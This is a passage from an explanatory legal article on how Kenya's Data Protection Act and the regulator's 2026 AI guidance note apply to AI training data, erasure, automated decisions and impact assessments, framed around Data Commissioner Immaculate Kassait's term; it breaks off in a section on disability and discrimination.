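# Immaculate Kassait on AI, automated decision-making and data protection in Kenya

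## The Data Commissioner's office and the law it enforces

Immaculate Kassait is a Kenyan lawyer who served as the country's first Data Commissioner, from November 2020 to November 2026. The Data Commissioner heads the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC), which enforces Kenya's Data Protection Act, 2019 (the Act). The Act is a privacy law that gives people rights over information about them and puts duties on the companies and public bodies that hold it. Kenya has no separate statute on artificial intelligence, so throughout Kassait's term the ODPC handled questions about what AI systems may do with people's information. EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would create such a statute, along with an AI Commissioner.

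### Kassait's career and succession

Kassait came to the job from the Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission, which runs Kenya's elections. Her posts there included Director of Voter Education and Partnerships, according to Capital FM's *Kenya* (2026). She had earlier worked at FIDA-Kenya, an association of women lawyers, and at the Institute for Education in Democracy. Parliament's ICT Committee vetted her in early November 2020. She told the committee that global technology companies would have to follow the Act when they process Kenyans' data, according to Techweez, a technology news site.

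She also chaired the taskforce that drafted the three sets of regulations under the Act, according to a conference biography, the Nigeria Data Protection Commission's *Immaculate Kassait, MBS*. The regulations, which date from 2021, cover general duties, registration, and complaints and enforcement. Kassait therefore helped write much of the detail she later enforced. *ODPC Immaculate Kassait Exits After Six Years* (Wakoba, 2026) reports that the office started with fewer than ten staff, many of them on loan from other agencies.

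The Data Commissioner serves a single six-year term. The Public Service Commission runs the recruitment, the President picks a nominee and the National Assembly must approve the choice. This time 152 people applied and the commission shortlisted 13, according to a report in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). On 9 November 2026 President William Ruto nominated Lydia Chelagat Sitienei, until then Corporation Secretary and Director of Legal Services at the Communications Authority of Kenya, the telecoms regulator. Sitienei pledged tougher enforcement as nominee, according to Kihaki's *Data Commissioner nominee pledges tougher privacy enforcement, proposes camera-free church zones*. On 2 December a report in Capital FM's *Kenya* (2026) announced that Parliament had approved the appointment. A new commissioner must also swear an oath, and no news of a swearing-in had appeared by the first days of December.

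### Whom the Act covers

The Act, which is meant to give effect to the constitutional right to privacy, came into force on 25 November 2019. Its current text, in Kenya Law's *Data Protection Act* (2019), applies to the processing of personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable human being, called the data subject. Processing covers almost anything done with that information, including collecting, storing, consulting, sharing or deleting it, or combining it with other data. Paper records are covered if they belong to a filing system.

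The Act applies to organisations that are established in Kenya and process data there, and to organisations with no presence in Kenya if they process the data of people located there. It therefore covers an AI company in California with users in Nairobi, even if enforcing it against that company would be difficult in practice.

The Act exempts purely personal or household activity, disclosures that a law or court order requires, and processing that is "necessary for national security or public interest". "Public interest" is potentially very broad. But under the opening of section 51, even exempt organisations must follow the principles of lawful processing, minimal collection, data quality and security. It is not obvious from the wording how much of the Act a government agency can avoid by invoking the public interest. Journalism, literature, art and research have their own partial exemptions.

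Most duties in the Act depend on whether an organisation is a data controller or a data processor. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. If a bank buys a fraud detection service and sends its customers' transactions to the vendor, the bank is ordinarily the controller and the vendor the processor. The two must sign a written contract under which the vendor acts only on the bank's instructions. If the vendor goes beyond those instructions, for example by using the transactions to build its own product, it becomes a controller for that processing.

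### Principles and lawful bases

Section 25 of the Act contains eight principles. Controllers and processors must:

- respect the data subject's right to privacy;
- process data lawfully, fairly and transparently;
- collect it for explicit, specified and legitimate purposes, and do nothing further with it that is incompatible with those purposes (purpose limitation);
- keep to data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose (data minimisation);
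- give a valid explanation whenever they ask for information about family or private affairs;
- keep data accurate and, where necessary, up to date;
- hold it in identifiable form no longer than the purpose requires;
- not transfer it out of Kenya without proof of adequate safeguards or the data subject's consent.

An organisation also needs a lawful basis, meaning a recognised reason for processing the data. Under section 30, this is either consent or the need to process the data for one of several listed purposes. These include performing a contract with the data subject, meeting a legal obligation, protecting someone's vital interests, carrying out public functions, and historical, statistical, journalistic, artistic or scientific work. The most flexible is "legitimate interests", which lets a business process data for its own ends unless the harm to the data subject makes that unwarranted.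 An organisation that relies on consent must be able to prove it, and the data subject can normally withdraw it at any time.

A controller that processes data without a lawful basis commits a crime. The general penalty on conviction is a fine of up to three million Kenyan shillings (KSh), up to ten years in prison, or both.

### What the ODPC can do

Anyone with a grievance under the Act can complain to the ODPC, orally or in writing, and the ODPC has ninety days to investigate and conclude the matter. It can also open an investigation on its own initiative, summon witnesses, demand documents, audit an organisation's systems and, with a court warrant, search premises. If it finds a breach, it can serve an enforcement notice ordering the organisation to take specified steps within a set period of at least 21 days. Ignoring the notice without a reasonable excuse is an offence punishable by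 a fine of up to KSh 5 million, up to two years in prison, or both.

The ODPC's other main instrument is the penalty notice, an administrative fine that needs no criminal conviction. Section 63 caps the fine at KSh 5 million or, for a business, 1% of the previous year's turnover, "whichever is lower". A company with a turnover of KSh 100 million therefore faces a maximum of KSh 1 million. The cap stops rising once turnover passes KSh 500 million, so one of the world's largest technology companies would face the same maximum as a mid-sized Kenyan lender. A fine of that size is unlikely to deter the biggest AI developers much.

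People who suffer damage, including distress, from a breach have a right to compensation from the organisation responsible. The section on compensation sets no upper limit. Organisations can appeal to the High Court against anything the ODPC orders.

In an exit interview in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), Kassait said that when the office chooses a penalty, it considers whether the organisation is a repeat offender, how serious the breach was, how many people it affected and whether the organisation has put things right. These factors are close to those in the Act, though the Act doesn't list the number of people affected separately, and it would presumably fall under "gravity".

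The ODPC has taken most of its formal action through rulings and orders, and has rarely issued penalty notices. According to figures that Wakoba gives, it received 6,817 complaints in its earlier planning period and issued 195 determinations, 100 enforcement notices and 12 penalty notices, or about one penalty notice for every 570 complaints. This ratio is not simply a sign of leniency, because the office first screens out complaints that fall outside its mandate and the Act also allows it to settle disputes by mediation.

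The ODPC's best-known case against a foreign company concerned Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that had scanned Kenyans' irises in exchange for digital tokens. In May 2025 the High Court ordered the project to delete, under the ODPC's supervision, the biometric data it had collected unlawfully. In January 2026 the ODPC confirmed that Tools for Humanity, the company behind the project, had complied. Because Worldcoin had operated in Kenya, the law was easier to enforce against it than against a company that only serves Kenyans from abroad. Kassait had told Parliament in 2020 that global companies would have to obey the Act, but she sounded less sure of Kenya's position by the time she left office. In the allAfrica interview, she said that talks with such companies are "always lopsided" when a country depends on other people's cloud infrastructure.

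### How a privacy law reaches AI

The Act does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", but it applies to AI through its definitions. "Data" includes information that equipment processes automatically, and "processing" covers any operation on personal data, with or without automation. Compiling customer records to train a model, running a loan applicant's details through the finished model and storing the result are therefore all processing. The Act also defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates a person, in particular to analyse or predict things such as health, behaviour or movements. This fairly describes what many commercial AI systems do. Sections 31 and 35 apply to such systems more directly. Section 31 requires a study of risks before high-risk processing, and section 35 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone.

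Under the same definitions, the Act does not cover an AI system that handles no personal data, however dangerous it may be in other ways.

The fullest account of how the regulator applies this law is the *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (the AI guidance note), issued by the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) and dated July 2026. Its most consequential step is to treat inferences about a person as personal data. If a lender's model uses an applicant's mobile money history to label the applicant a high risk, the ODPC considers that label the applicant's personal data, even though the applicant never supplied it. The statutory test is whether information relates to an identifiable person, regardless of where the information came from. Behavioural profiles, risk scores and predictions all meet that test, as do a system's classifications, recommendations and decisions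 when they are about someone identifiable.

The applicant can therefore ask to see the score as well as the data behind it. The lender must be open about drawing such conclusions and treat the applicant fairly when using them. The ODPC adds that a system that infers health or ethnicity from innocuous inputs may itself be producing sensitive personal data, the category with the tightest rules. In Kenya this category includes property details and marital status, so a model's predictions about whether a customer is married or owns land could also count as sensitive data.

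The reading fits the words of the Act well, but some of the rights are hard to apply to predictions. Section 26 gives people a right to correct "false or misleading data", but a score that puts someone's chance of default at 30% does not become false when that person repays. The ODPC partly deals with this by applying the right to the inputs, so a person whose score is based on inaccurate data can have the data corrected and the score reviewed. This does less for someone who objects that the model draws the wrong conclusion from accurate data. The interpretation is the regulator's own, and the High Court could reject it on appeal.

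### The AI guidance note: scope, weight and status

The AI guidance note is for public and private organisations that develop AI systems trained on personal data, deploy systems that process it, buy AI as a service involving it, or use AI in automated decisions that affect people's rights or interests. It defines five roles:

| Role | Who it is |
|---|---|
| AI developer | designs, builds, trains or substantially modifies a system or model |
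| AI provider | makes a system or model available to others |
| Foundation model provider | develops or provides a large, broadly trained model that others can adapt |
| AI deployer | uses a system in its own operations |
| AI user | a person who operates a system under a deployer's authority |

An "AI user" in this sense can be a bank's loan officer, while the bank's customer is a data subject. The Act's two roles, controller and processor, still apply alongside these five. An AI provider may be a processor for one client and a controller for another, depending on who determines the purposes and means of the processing, and the ODPC expects organisations to work out and document which role applies. A Mwanaspoti commentary, *New data guidelines good for consumer protection*, welcomed the broad scope but doubted that the ODPC could enforce it against AI developers with no physical presence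 in Kenya.

Section 74 of the Act allows the Data Commissioner to issue guidelines, but the power to make regulations belongs to the Cabinet Secretary responsible for ICT. An enforcement or penalty notice must be based on a failure to comply with the Act, so departing from the AI guidance note does not in itself break the law. This is true even though the ODPC calls the note a "minimum standard" and much of it sets out what organisations "shall" do. Few compliance officers will want to ignore the note, however, because the ODPC also investigates complaints.

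The ODPC's guidance differs from the Act in places. PPC Land, a trade publication on digital advertising, pointed to the rules on data protection officers, the staff who oversee an organisation's compliance. Under section 24 of the Act, an organisation "may" appoint one, but the ODPC's table of high-risk uses makes an officer mandatory for AI in health diagnostics and for biometric recognition. The wording of the Act would support a hospital that challenged this requirement.

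It is unclear whether the AI guidance note is final. In August 2026 PPC Land reported that it was marked as a draft and had no commencement date. That would fit the office's practice, since earlier in the year it published four other notes for comment on a page titled Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Draft Guidance Notes*, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists an August consultation on a companion note about emerging technologies. The document also looks unfinished because its table of contents has a word-processing error where the foreword's page number should be. However, the Mwanaspoti commentary treats the note as published, and in November Kassait said, in allAfrica's paraphrase, that the ODPC "had issued guidance" on AI. She may have meant this note, even if it was still a draft.

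No later or final version has been found. For organisations using AI in Kenya, this uncertainty matters mainly where the note goes further than the Act, as with data protection officers. Duties under the Act are binding whatever the note's status.

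## Personal data used to train AI systems

Developers train an AI model by giving it many examples and adjusting it until its output improves. A lender might use the records of past borrowers, while a chatbot company uses vast amounts of text. Many of these examples contain personal data that people shared for another reason, such as getting a loan or talking to friends. As Data Commissioner, Kassait several times raised the problem of organisations collecting data for one purpose and then feeding it into AI for another.

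### Kassait's warnings

Kassait spoke about the unauthorised use of data to create AI models at the Law Society of Kenya's annual conference in Kwale County on 15 August 2024. According to the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Compliance with Data Protection Regulations in Wake of Growing AI Regulations*, she also raised increased collection of personal data and a lack of informed consent. She advised lawyers to check whether data protection law applies before they process any data, and then to respect people's rights and put safeguards in place. The report of her speech omits the year, but the Law Society of Kenya's *Annual Conference Program 2024* (2024) lists her on 15 August, speaking about data protection in legal practices that adopt AI.

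The problem could arise in a law office if an advocate pastes a client's file into a chatbot to get a summary, and the company behind the chatbot keeps the text to train its next model. The client gave the advocate the file to get legal advice, and may never have heard of the company.

Kassait described the same pattern when she left office. In allAfrica's *Kassait Warns Kenya Is Playing Catch-Up As Foreign Firms Control Digital Infrastructure* (2026), she spoke of organisations that collect personal information and later put it into AI tools to develop products. She asked, "Did they tell the data subject that the data will be repurposed?" She added that the problem gets harder when information passes between controllers, processors and AI platforms, so organisations need clear lines of accountability. In the law office example, the chatbot company probably acts as the advocate's processor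 while it writes the summary and becomes a controller, with its own duties to the client, once it trains its own model on the file.

In Mwanaspoti's *Data Commissioner on why you should not reveal all personal details*, Kassait also objected that "somebody else is making money out of" people's old social media activity. She was talking about analytics in general, but the complaint applies equally to AI training.

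In the exit interview, Kassait asked whether people are told about new uses of their data. The law requires more than disclosure, because an organisation can be entirely open about a new use and still have no right to it.

### Purpose and compatibility

The AI guidance note, which may still be a draft, applies the purpose limitation rule to training. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner expects an organisation to first write down a specific, lawful purpose for the training. "Improving our services" would probably be too vague, because the purpose must be precise enough for the organisation to identify a lawful basis and assess the risks.

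If the organisation already holds the data, it must then compare the new purpose with the original one. The ODPC tells it to consider the nature of the data, what the data subjects would reasonably expect and how the new use could affect them. For example, a phone company's customers would hardly be surprised if it used records of dropped calls to train a model that predicts network faults. They would have much more reason to object if it used their call records to train a credit-scoring model for sale to lenders.

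It is less clear what the company can do when the new purpose fails this test. The ODPC's guidance rules out repurposing without a "fresh legal basis or compatibility assessment", which suggests that any of the lawful bases in the Act might be enough. But regulation 6 of Kenya Law's *The Data Protection (General) Regulations* (2022), one of the three sets of regulations that Kassait's taskforce drafted, requires an organisation with an incompatible new purpose to seek fresh consent. Only the regulations are binding, so it would be risky for a company to rely on another lawful basis instead of asking people for consent.

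### The hospital's patient records

The ODPC illustrates the rule with a public hospital that collects patient records to provide healthcare. A commercial vendor wants the records to train a diagnostic tool that it will license to customers. The ODPC considers this incompatible with the original purpose, so the hospital can't hand over the records "without further assessment and legal authority".

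Several provisions of the Act, as published by Kenya Law, support the same conclusion. A controller commits an offence if it discloses data in a way incompatible with the purpose of collection without a lawful excuse. Section 46 restricts the processing of health data to healthcare providers, people working under their responsibility and people with a legal duty of confidentiality. It doesn't list the patient's consent as an alternative. The hospital might therefore need both the patients' consent and a vendor bound by confidentiality.

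Section 53 treats further processing as compatible with the original purpose if it is "solely" for research, historical or statistical purposes. A university study of whether an algorithm can detect tuberculosis would qualify fairly easily. The vendor might argue that building a diagnostic tool is also scientific research, but that would be much harder to defend for a product it intends to license.

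The hospital could instead hire the vendor, as its processor, to build a tool for its own patients. That purpose is much closer to healthcare, though the hospital would still have to assess it. It could also anonymise the records, since the Act doesn't apply to data that no longer relates to an identifiable person. Removing names may not be enough. The ODPC warns that others can re-identify people by linking datasets, and a patient with a rare disease in a small town could be recognisable from age and diagnosis alone.

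### Consent and legitimate interests

A compatible use of personal data still needs a lawful basis. If an organisation isn't using consent, the General Regulations require it to choose one basis before it starts processing. For most private AI developers, the realistic choices are consent and legitimate interests.

The ODPC accepts consent only if the person was told that the organisation would use AI and what data would go into it, and then agreed to that specific processing. It rejects consent where the organisation has much more power than the individual, as an employer does, or where people cannot use a service without agreeing. The regulations also rule out consent that an organisation infers from silence, bundles with other purposes or makes a non-negotiable part of its terms. A general reference to "developing new technologies" in an app's terms is therefore very unlikely to count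 as consent.

A company that relies on legitimate interests must write an assessment that identifies the interest, shows that the processing is necessary and weighs it against people's rights. The ODPC warns that this basis "may not be appropriate" for some high-risk uses, such as large-scale profiling or processing sensitive data, but doesn't ban it for them. The developer of a language model could argue that it isn't trying to profile anyone. It would have more trouble arguing that it doesn't process sensitive data, because Kenya's definition includes family details and beliefs, which appear in almost any large collection of ordinary writing.

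Section 37 of the Act could be a bigger obstacle. It prohibits the use of personal data for commercial purposes without express consent, unless a written law authorises the use and the organisation informed people when it collected the data. The regulations define commercial purposes as advancing "commercial or economic interests", which seems broad enough to include training a model for sale. On that reading, legitimate interests would be of little use to commercial developers. But the regulations under this section deal almost entirely with direct marketing, so a court might limit section 37 to that. The ODPC's guidance on lawful bases for AI doesn't discuss section 37, which is a serious gap for anyone trying to follow the guidance.

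### Scraped data

Many developers get their training data by scraping, using software to copy material from websites in bulk. The ODPC's position is that public availability does not "of itself" provide a lawful basis for training on personal data. This follows from the structure of the Act. Section 28 lets an organisation collect data from a source other than the data subject if that person deliberately made it public, but this covers only where the data comes from. The organisation still needs a lawful basis under section 30 to use it. The permission is also limited to what people make public about themselves, which matters a great deal on social media. For example, if someone posts about a friend's illness, the friend has not made that information public.

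The ODPC gives the example of Savannah Analytics, an invented firm that wants to train a language model on social media posts. The firm has to ask whether people published the posts in a way that permits AI training, whether it has a lawful basis, and whether anonymised or synthetic (artificially generated) text would do instead. The ODPC doesn't answer these questions. Getting consent from millions of strangers is impractical, and the firm has no contract with them, so a commercial scraper would probably have to rely on legitimate interests and on section 37 not applying.

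According to PPC Land's *Kenya forces impact assessments on recommendation engines and 7 other AI uses*, the European Data Protection Board reached a similar position in July 2026. It concluded that consent is unlikely to work for collection on this scale, and that publishing something on an open web page does not mean agreeing to its use for training.

Platforms can also train on what their own users have posted. *Ethical AI Development in Kenya* (Kaaniru, 2025) cites a Meta official's confirmation that the company had used public posts going back to 2007, and adds that only users in the European Union could opt out. A Kenyan who posted holiday photographs on Facebook in 2009 could hardly have expected this use. If reasonable expectations matter as much as the ODPC says, it would be hard to call compatible.

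### Collecting less and deleting afterwards

An organisation with a lawful basis may still use only the data it needs. In her exit interviews, Kassait said developers shouldn't collect data such as "people's contacts, their health data" just because they can. She wanted them to limit what they collect while designing a product, as section 41 of the Act requires. The ODPC gives the example of a lender that trains a credit-scoring model on contact lists and social media activity as well as financial records. The ODPC considers the extra data unnecessary and its use therefore unlawful.

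The rule is easier to apply to a credit model than to a general-purpose chatbot. A lender can test whether contact lists improve its predictions, though a small improvement wouldn't necessarily justify the intrusion. A chatbot has no single task that determines what data is necessary, and developers can nearly always say that more text helps. The ODPC tells organisations not to assume this, and to prefer aggregated, pseudonymised or synthetic data where it would serve the purpose. It also recommends techniques such as federated learning, which trains a model on records where they are already stored instead of gathering them in one place.

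The ODPC expects the organisation to delete or anonymise the training data once training is complete, unless it has a separate lawful basis for keeping it. This is stricter than section 39 of the Act, which also allows the organisation to pseudonymise the data by replacing names with codes and keeping the key elsewhere. For a company that updates its model every few weeks, it isn't obvious when training is complete. A company that has deleted its dataset may also be unable to tell someone later whether their data was in it.

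### Erasure from a trained model

Deleting the dataset doesn't necessarily remove the data from the model. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and one person's record may slightly affect many of them, so there is usually no single entry to delete. Yet a model can memorise parts of its training data, and attackers can sometimes reconstruct those parts or work out whether a particular person's record was included.

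Under section 40 of the Act, people can ask an organisation to erase data that is irrelevant, excessive or unlawfully obtained, or that it no longer has authority to keep. The ODPC expects developers to remove such data from their training datasets. If they can't feasibly remove it from a model's weights, the ODPC asks them to document why, adopt other measures to reduce the harm and keep a procedure for handling erasure requests.

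"Feasible" could mean several things here. A developer that still has its dataset can usually remove the record and retrain the model from scratch. This might take an afternoon for a small credit model, but it could cost millions of dollars for a large language model. In most cases, feasibility therefore depends on how much a company should have to spend, and the ODPC gives no threshold.

This allowance also has a weak legal basis. The General Regulations list the exceptions to the right of erasure, including freedom of expression, legal obligations, public tasks and certain research, but they don't list technical difficulty. A developer would have a better argument that a model's weights aren't personal data unless someone can recover a person's details from them. If a court agreed, the right wouldn't apply to many models. Otherwise, the ODPC would be allowing an exception that isn't in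 the regulations.

How useful the right still is depends on why someone wants to use it. The ODPC expects companies with generative AI systems to let people seek correction or deletion when their details appear in the output. A reliable filter would solve most of the problem for someone who fears that a chatbot will reveal their home address. It would do little for a patient who objects to a company profiting from their medical history, because the model would keep whatever it had learned. Withdrawing consent wouldn't change this, since the earlier processing remains lawful under section 32. A person whose data was used unlawfully from the start is in a stronger position, because the ODPC can order the company to remedy the breach. Its powers seem broad enough to make the company retrain the model or stop using it.

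### How people would find out

None of these rights is much use to people who don't know that a company has trained a model on their data. Organisations must state their purposes before they collect data, as far as practicable, but a company that wrote its notice in 2021 couldn't have listed a model it thought of in 2025. A request for fresh consent should alert people to a new use that is incompatible with the original purpose, but a company that decides for itself that the use is compatible doesn't need to ask. It should still tell people, because they have a general right to know how an organisation will use their data, but few outsiders would notice if it didn't.

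When an organisation gets personal data from other sources, the General Regulations require it to inform each person within fourteen days, with no exception for large datasets. A firm that scrapes ten million posts would have to contact everyone identifiable in them, often without an address, and few firms seem likely to do so.

People can also send an organisation an access request, which it must answer within seven days, free of charge. It must disclose its purposes, the recipients of the data and any information it has about the source. This could work well with a bank or phone company, but it works badly with a scraper the person has never heard of. The ODPC's public register of controllers and processors can help people find such a company, but only if it has registered. Asking a chatbot for the personal data it was trained on is not a reliable alternative, because its answer may come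 from a web search or be made up.

The commentary in Mwanaspoti predicted that regulators would often learn of harmful AI systems only when consumers complained, after the damage was done. People may never complain about the use of their data for training, because most people see no sign of it. The ODPC would have to use its power to audit companies without a complaint. In its guidance, the ODPC tells developers to record the source of each training dataset and the lawful basis they relied on, which would at least give auditors a starting point.

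## Automated decisions, profiling and impact assessments

An organisation can use a trained model to decide who gets a loan, a job or a house. The Kenyan government uses automated decision-making to run its affordable housing platform, according to CIPIT (2024), a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. Genga (2025) adds private-sector examples, including the credit service Tala, in *A review of the adequacy of Kenya's and South Africa's data protection*.

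### The right in section 35

Section 35 of the Act gives everyone the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, if those decisions have legal effects or significantly affect them. The Act doesn't define a significant effect, but the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner includes decisions on credit, employment, insurance, housing, healthcare, education and access to public services in its AI guidance note. A shopping app's choice of which shoes to display would almost certainly fall below the threshold.

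The right does not apply if the decision is:

- necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the data controller;
- authorised by a law that binds the controller and contains suitable safeguards; or
- based on the person's consent.

These exceptions cover a lot of commercial activity, since most lenders and insurers can point to a contract. However, they only remove the right to avoid an automated decision. An organisation that relies on an exception must still tell the person about the decision and reconsider it on request. Genga concludes that people won't be alerted when an exception applies. The text published by Kenya Law doesn't support this, because the exceptions apply to subsection (1) and the duty to notify is in subsection (3). If the exceptions also removed that duty, organisations would only have to notify people of decisions that were already unlawful.

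The organisation must notify the person in writing, as soon as reasonably practicable, that it took the decision solely by automated processing. The person can then ask it to reconsider the decision or take a new one that isn't solely automated. The organisation must consider any relevant information the person provides, comply with the request and report the outcome in writing. Complying means looking at the case again, and the outcome may be the same.

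The Act sets no fixed deadline for the request or the response. People may make their request "after a reasonable period" from receiving the notice, which, taken literally, would force them to wait before they could object. CIPIT's *A Comparative Perspective On Privacy Safeguards in Kenya and Uganda Data Protection* treats the phrase as a time limit and contrasts it with Uganda's fixed limit of 21 days. The organisation then has its own "reasonable period" to respond, so the right could be useless to someone who needs a loan to pay school fees next week.

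### What regulation 22 adds

Genga criticises section 35 because it doesn't oblige organisations to explain their automated decisions. Regulation 22 of the General Regulations, which Genga doesn't discuss, fills much of this gap. The Kenya Law text of the regulation contains nine duties. An organisation must tell people when it uses automated decision-making, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and likely consequences. It must also let them obtain human intervention and express their point of view.

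Four of the duties concern the quality of the system, and the ODPC repeats these in the AI guidance note. Organisations must:

- prevent errors;
- use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures;
- have technical and organisational measures to correct inaccuracies and minimise the risk of errors;
- process data in a way that "eliminates discriminatory effects and bias".

The other duties are to ensure transparency and fairness, including by giving people a way to oppose profiling, and to carry out an impact assessment where section 31 requires one.

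If a court took the duty to eliminate bias literally, probably no model could meet it, because error rates nearly always differ somewhat between groups. In its own example, the ODPC more realistically expects a lender to test for "unjustified adverse outcomes" for groups of applicants.

### Impact assessments under section 31

An organisation must carry out an impact assessment before starting any processing likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Kassait recommended these assessments in her 2024 speech to the Law Society. Regulation 49 lists ten kinds of high-risk processing, including automated decisions with significant effects, large-scale processing, the use of biometric or children's data and the combination of datasets from different sources. It also lists any "innovative use or application of new technological or organizational solutions", which could by itself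 cover most AI projects.

The assessment must contain:

- a systematic description of the processing and its purposes, including any legitimate interest the organisation is pursuing;
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate;
- an assessment of the risks to data subjects;
- the measures that will address those risks and demonstrate compliance with the Act.

If the assessment indicates that the processing would be high-risk, the organisation must consult the Data Commissioner before starting. The Commissioner can recommend changes or advise that the plan is likely to break the law. If the Commissioner does not reply within sixty days of the organisation submitting its report, the report counts as approved and the processing may start, so an overstretched regulator could approve a facial recognition system without replying.

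It isn't clear whether organisations have to submit every report. Section 31(5) says that reports "shall be submitted sixty days prior to the processing", without limiting this to the riskiest projects. Yet the ODPC's checklist for AI tells organisations to keep the assessment for inspection, which would make little sense if the office already had a copy. A cautious company would submit the report anyway and allow two months for a reply.

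### A loan application from start to finish

In August 2025 Kassait urged digital lenders to adopt "transparency, accountability, and strong safeguards", according to an ODPC bulletin (2025). The AI guidance note is more specific and includes the example of Jua Kali Credit, a fictional lender that scores applicants using their mobile money history and how they use their phones.

Jua Kali has to complete an impact assessment before launch. It would need to describe the data and the model, and consider whether it needs the phone data. The risks might include unfair scores for traders with seasonal incomes or families who share a phone. The ODPC also expects a lender to test its human review process before scoring real applicants.

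The lender must tell applicants in its privacy notice that AI will score them, what data it will use, how the score affects the loan and how to ask for human review. Jua Kali's lawful basis is the loan contract for the application data and legitimate interests for fraud checks.

Suppose a market trader applies for KSh 10,000 and the system refuses within seconds. Nobody at the company has looked at the application, and losing access to credit is a significant effect, so section 35 applies. Jua Kali would probably rely on the contract exception. It would have to show that the automated decision was necessary even though an employee could have assessed the application. Its best argument is that very small loans aren't worth offering if staff have to read every application. Genga found that no court had tested section 35, so it is uncertain whether this kind of commercial necessity is enough.

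Even if the exception applies, Jua Kali must tell the trader in writing that the refusal was automated. A text message saying "your application was unsuccessful" would not meet this requirement. If the trader asks, the lender must also explain the main factors behind the score. Being told that the account was empty for most of March, and not just that the score was 412, gives the trader something to dispute.

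The trader might reply that illness had closed the stall in March and that sales have since recovered. Requesting a new decision would be safer than requesting a reconsideration, because section 35 doesn't expressly require a human to reconsider the decision, and the lender could argue that running the model again was enough. The ODPC's guidance rules this out by requiring review by a human with the authority to reverse or modify the decision. A call centre worker who can only confirm the result wouldn't qualify. After the review, Jua Kali must tell the trader in writing what steps it took and what the outcome was.

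Lenders should be careful about copying another of the ODPC's examples, in which a credit model uses mobile transactions and "social metadata". The ODPC doesn't define the term or object to the practice, though elsewhere in the note it condemns lenders for collecting contact lists and social media activity.

### The ODPC's lists of risky uses

The ODPC classes seven types of AI application as high-risk:

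- credit scoring and financial decisions;
- health diagnostics and clinical decision support;
- biometric recognition;
- employment screening and monitoring;
- education;
- generative AI platforms;
- law enforcement and public safety.

For all of these it expects an impact assessment, meaningful human review of automated decisions and regular audits. Some have extra requirements. For example, employers must tell candidates and staff about AI screening tools, and police forces need specific statutory authority.

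A separate table covers twelve common uses:

| Impact assessment | Uses |
|---|---|
| Required | Scoring loan applicants; diagnosing illness from patients' records; checking customers' identity by facial recognition; recommending content to consumers; assessing students and adapting lessons to them; screening and ranking job applicants; detecting payment fraud; monitoring employees' productivity |
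| Required unless a documented review finds the risk to be low | Generative AI chatbots with no personal data input; internal email spam filters; translation tools with anonymised inputs |
| Not required | Predictive maintenance of industrial equipment without personal data |

PPC Land drew attention to the inclusion of recommendation engines, which puts them in the same category as facial recognition. The ODPC included them because such platforms profile consumers on a large scale and may infer sensitive information. The requirement seems reasonable for a large video platform, since a person's viewing history can reveal a lot about their health or religion. Section 35 would rarely apply to the same engine, because a video suggestion doesn't usually have a significant effect on anyone.

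The two lists don't match exactly. Recommendation engines always need an assessment but aren't among the seven high-risk categories. Generative AI platforms are on that list, but a chatbot may not need an assessment if it takes no personal data as input. This exception is probably narrow in practice, since people often type personal details into chatbots.

### Token reviewers and AI-assisted decisions

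A company might try to avoid section 35 by adding a human who approves whatever the software recommends. If an employee clicks through 500 loan refusals an hour, the company could say that its decisions aren't "solely" automated. Regulation 22 supports that argument because it defines an automated decision as one made "without any human involvement". The ODPC instead defines it as one made "without any meaningful human involvement", and expects reviewers to have suitable authority, competence and information.

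The Act supports the ODPC's approach better than the regulation does. Section 35 depends on what a decision is based on, regardless of who signs it. If the employee sees only the score and always follows it, the decision is still based solely on automated processing. Regulation 22's definition applies only within that regulation, and section 35 lets the Cabinet Secretary add safeguards but doesn't mention narrowing the right. A token reviewer therefore probably wouldn't free the company from section 35, but might free it from regulation 22, including the duty to explain the logic, unless a court read the regulation in line with the Act.

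Section 35 is harder to apply to decisions with real human involvement. A loan officer might spend ten minutes on an application but rely heavily on the model's score. The ODPC's checklist calls for human review, on request, of systems that "make or significantly contribute to decisions". Section 35 doesn't go that far, because a decision isn't solely automated if a model only contributes to it. The ODPC could instead rely on the principle of fairness, since regulation 36 lists human intervention to reduce bias as an element of fairness. This might justify requiring lenders to have human checks in general, but it is a weak basis for giving each rejected applicant a right to a second decision.

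An applicant who has no claim under section 35 can still ask to see the score, correct the data behind it and object to profiling. The lender may also need an impact assessment, because large-scale processing requires one even when humans make the final decisions.

Genga argues that people should get an explanation whether a decision is wholly, largely or partly automated. This would remove the incentive to add a token reviewer. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) says "solely", as Kenya's law does, so Kenya's wording isn't narrower on this point. Genga mistakenly contrasts the two, saying that the GDPR covers "largely" automated decisions.

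### Where the ODPC goes beyond the Act

The AI guidance note tells organisations to ensure that significant decisions "are not made solely by automated means without meaningful human involvement". It doesn't mention the exceptions for contracts, legal authority and consent. On a literal reading, Jua Kali couldn't refuse anyone automatically, even with their consent.

The ODPC's own examples suggest that it doesn't mean this. In one, which the ODPC presents as good practice, Harambee Bank's software automatically suspends accounts flagged for suspected fraud, and the bank trains staff to help customers request human review. The note also repeats regulation 22's duties for organisations that take solely automated decisions, and those duties would be largely pointless if nobody could take such decisions. The office probably means that automation is acceptable if people can get a proper human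 review. A company that met the conditions of a statutory exception and offered such a review would have a strong defence if the ODPC enforced the stricter wording.

The note is also inconsistent about data protection officers. The ODPC makes them mandatory for health diagnostics and biometric recognition, but elsewhere it describes appointing one as only "strongly advisable" and acknowledges that the Act leaves the choice to the organisation.

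### Disability and discrimination

Genga examines whether the Act protects people with disabilities from discriminatory algorithms. The Act's definition of sensitive personal data includes health but doesn't mention disability. Some information about disability, such as a hospital record of a spinal injury, counts as health data. Other information may not, particularly if it comes from an employer, a social service or an assistive device. For example, a website could infer from a visitor's use of a screen reader that they are blind, and an insurer could use that inference to raise premiums.

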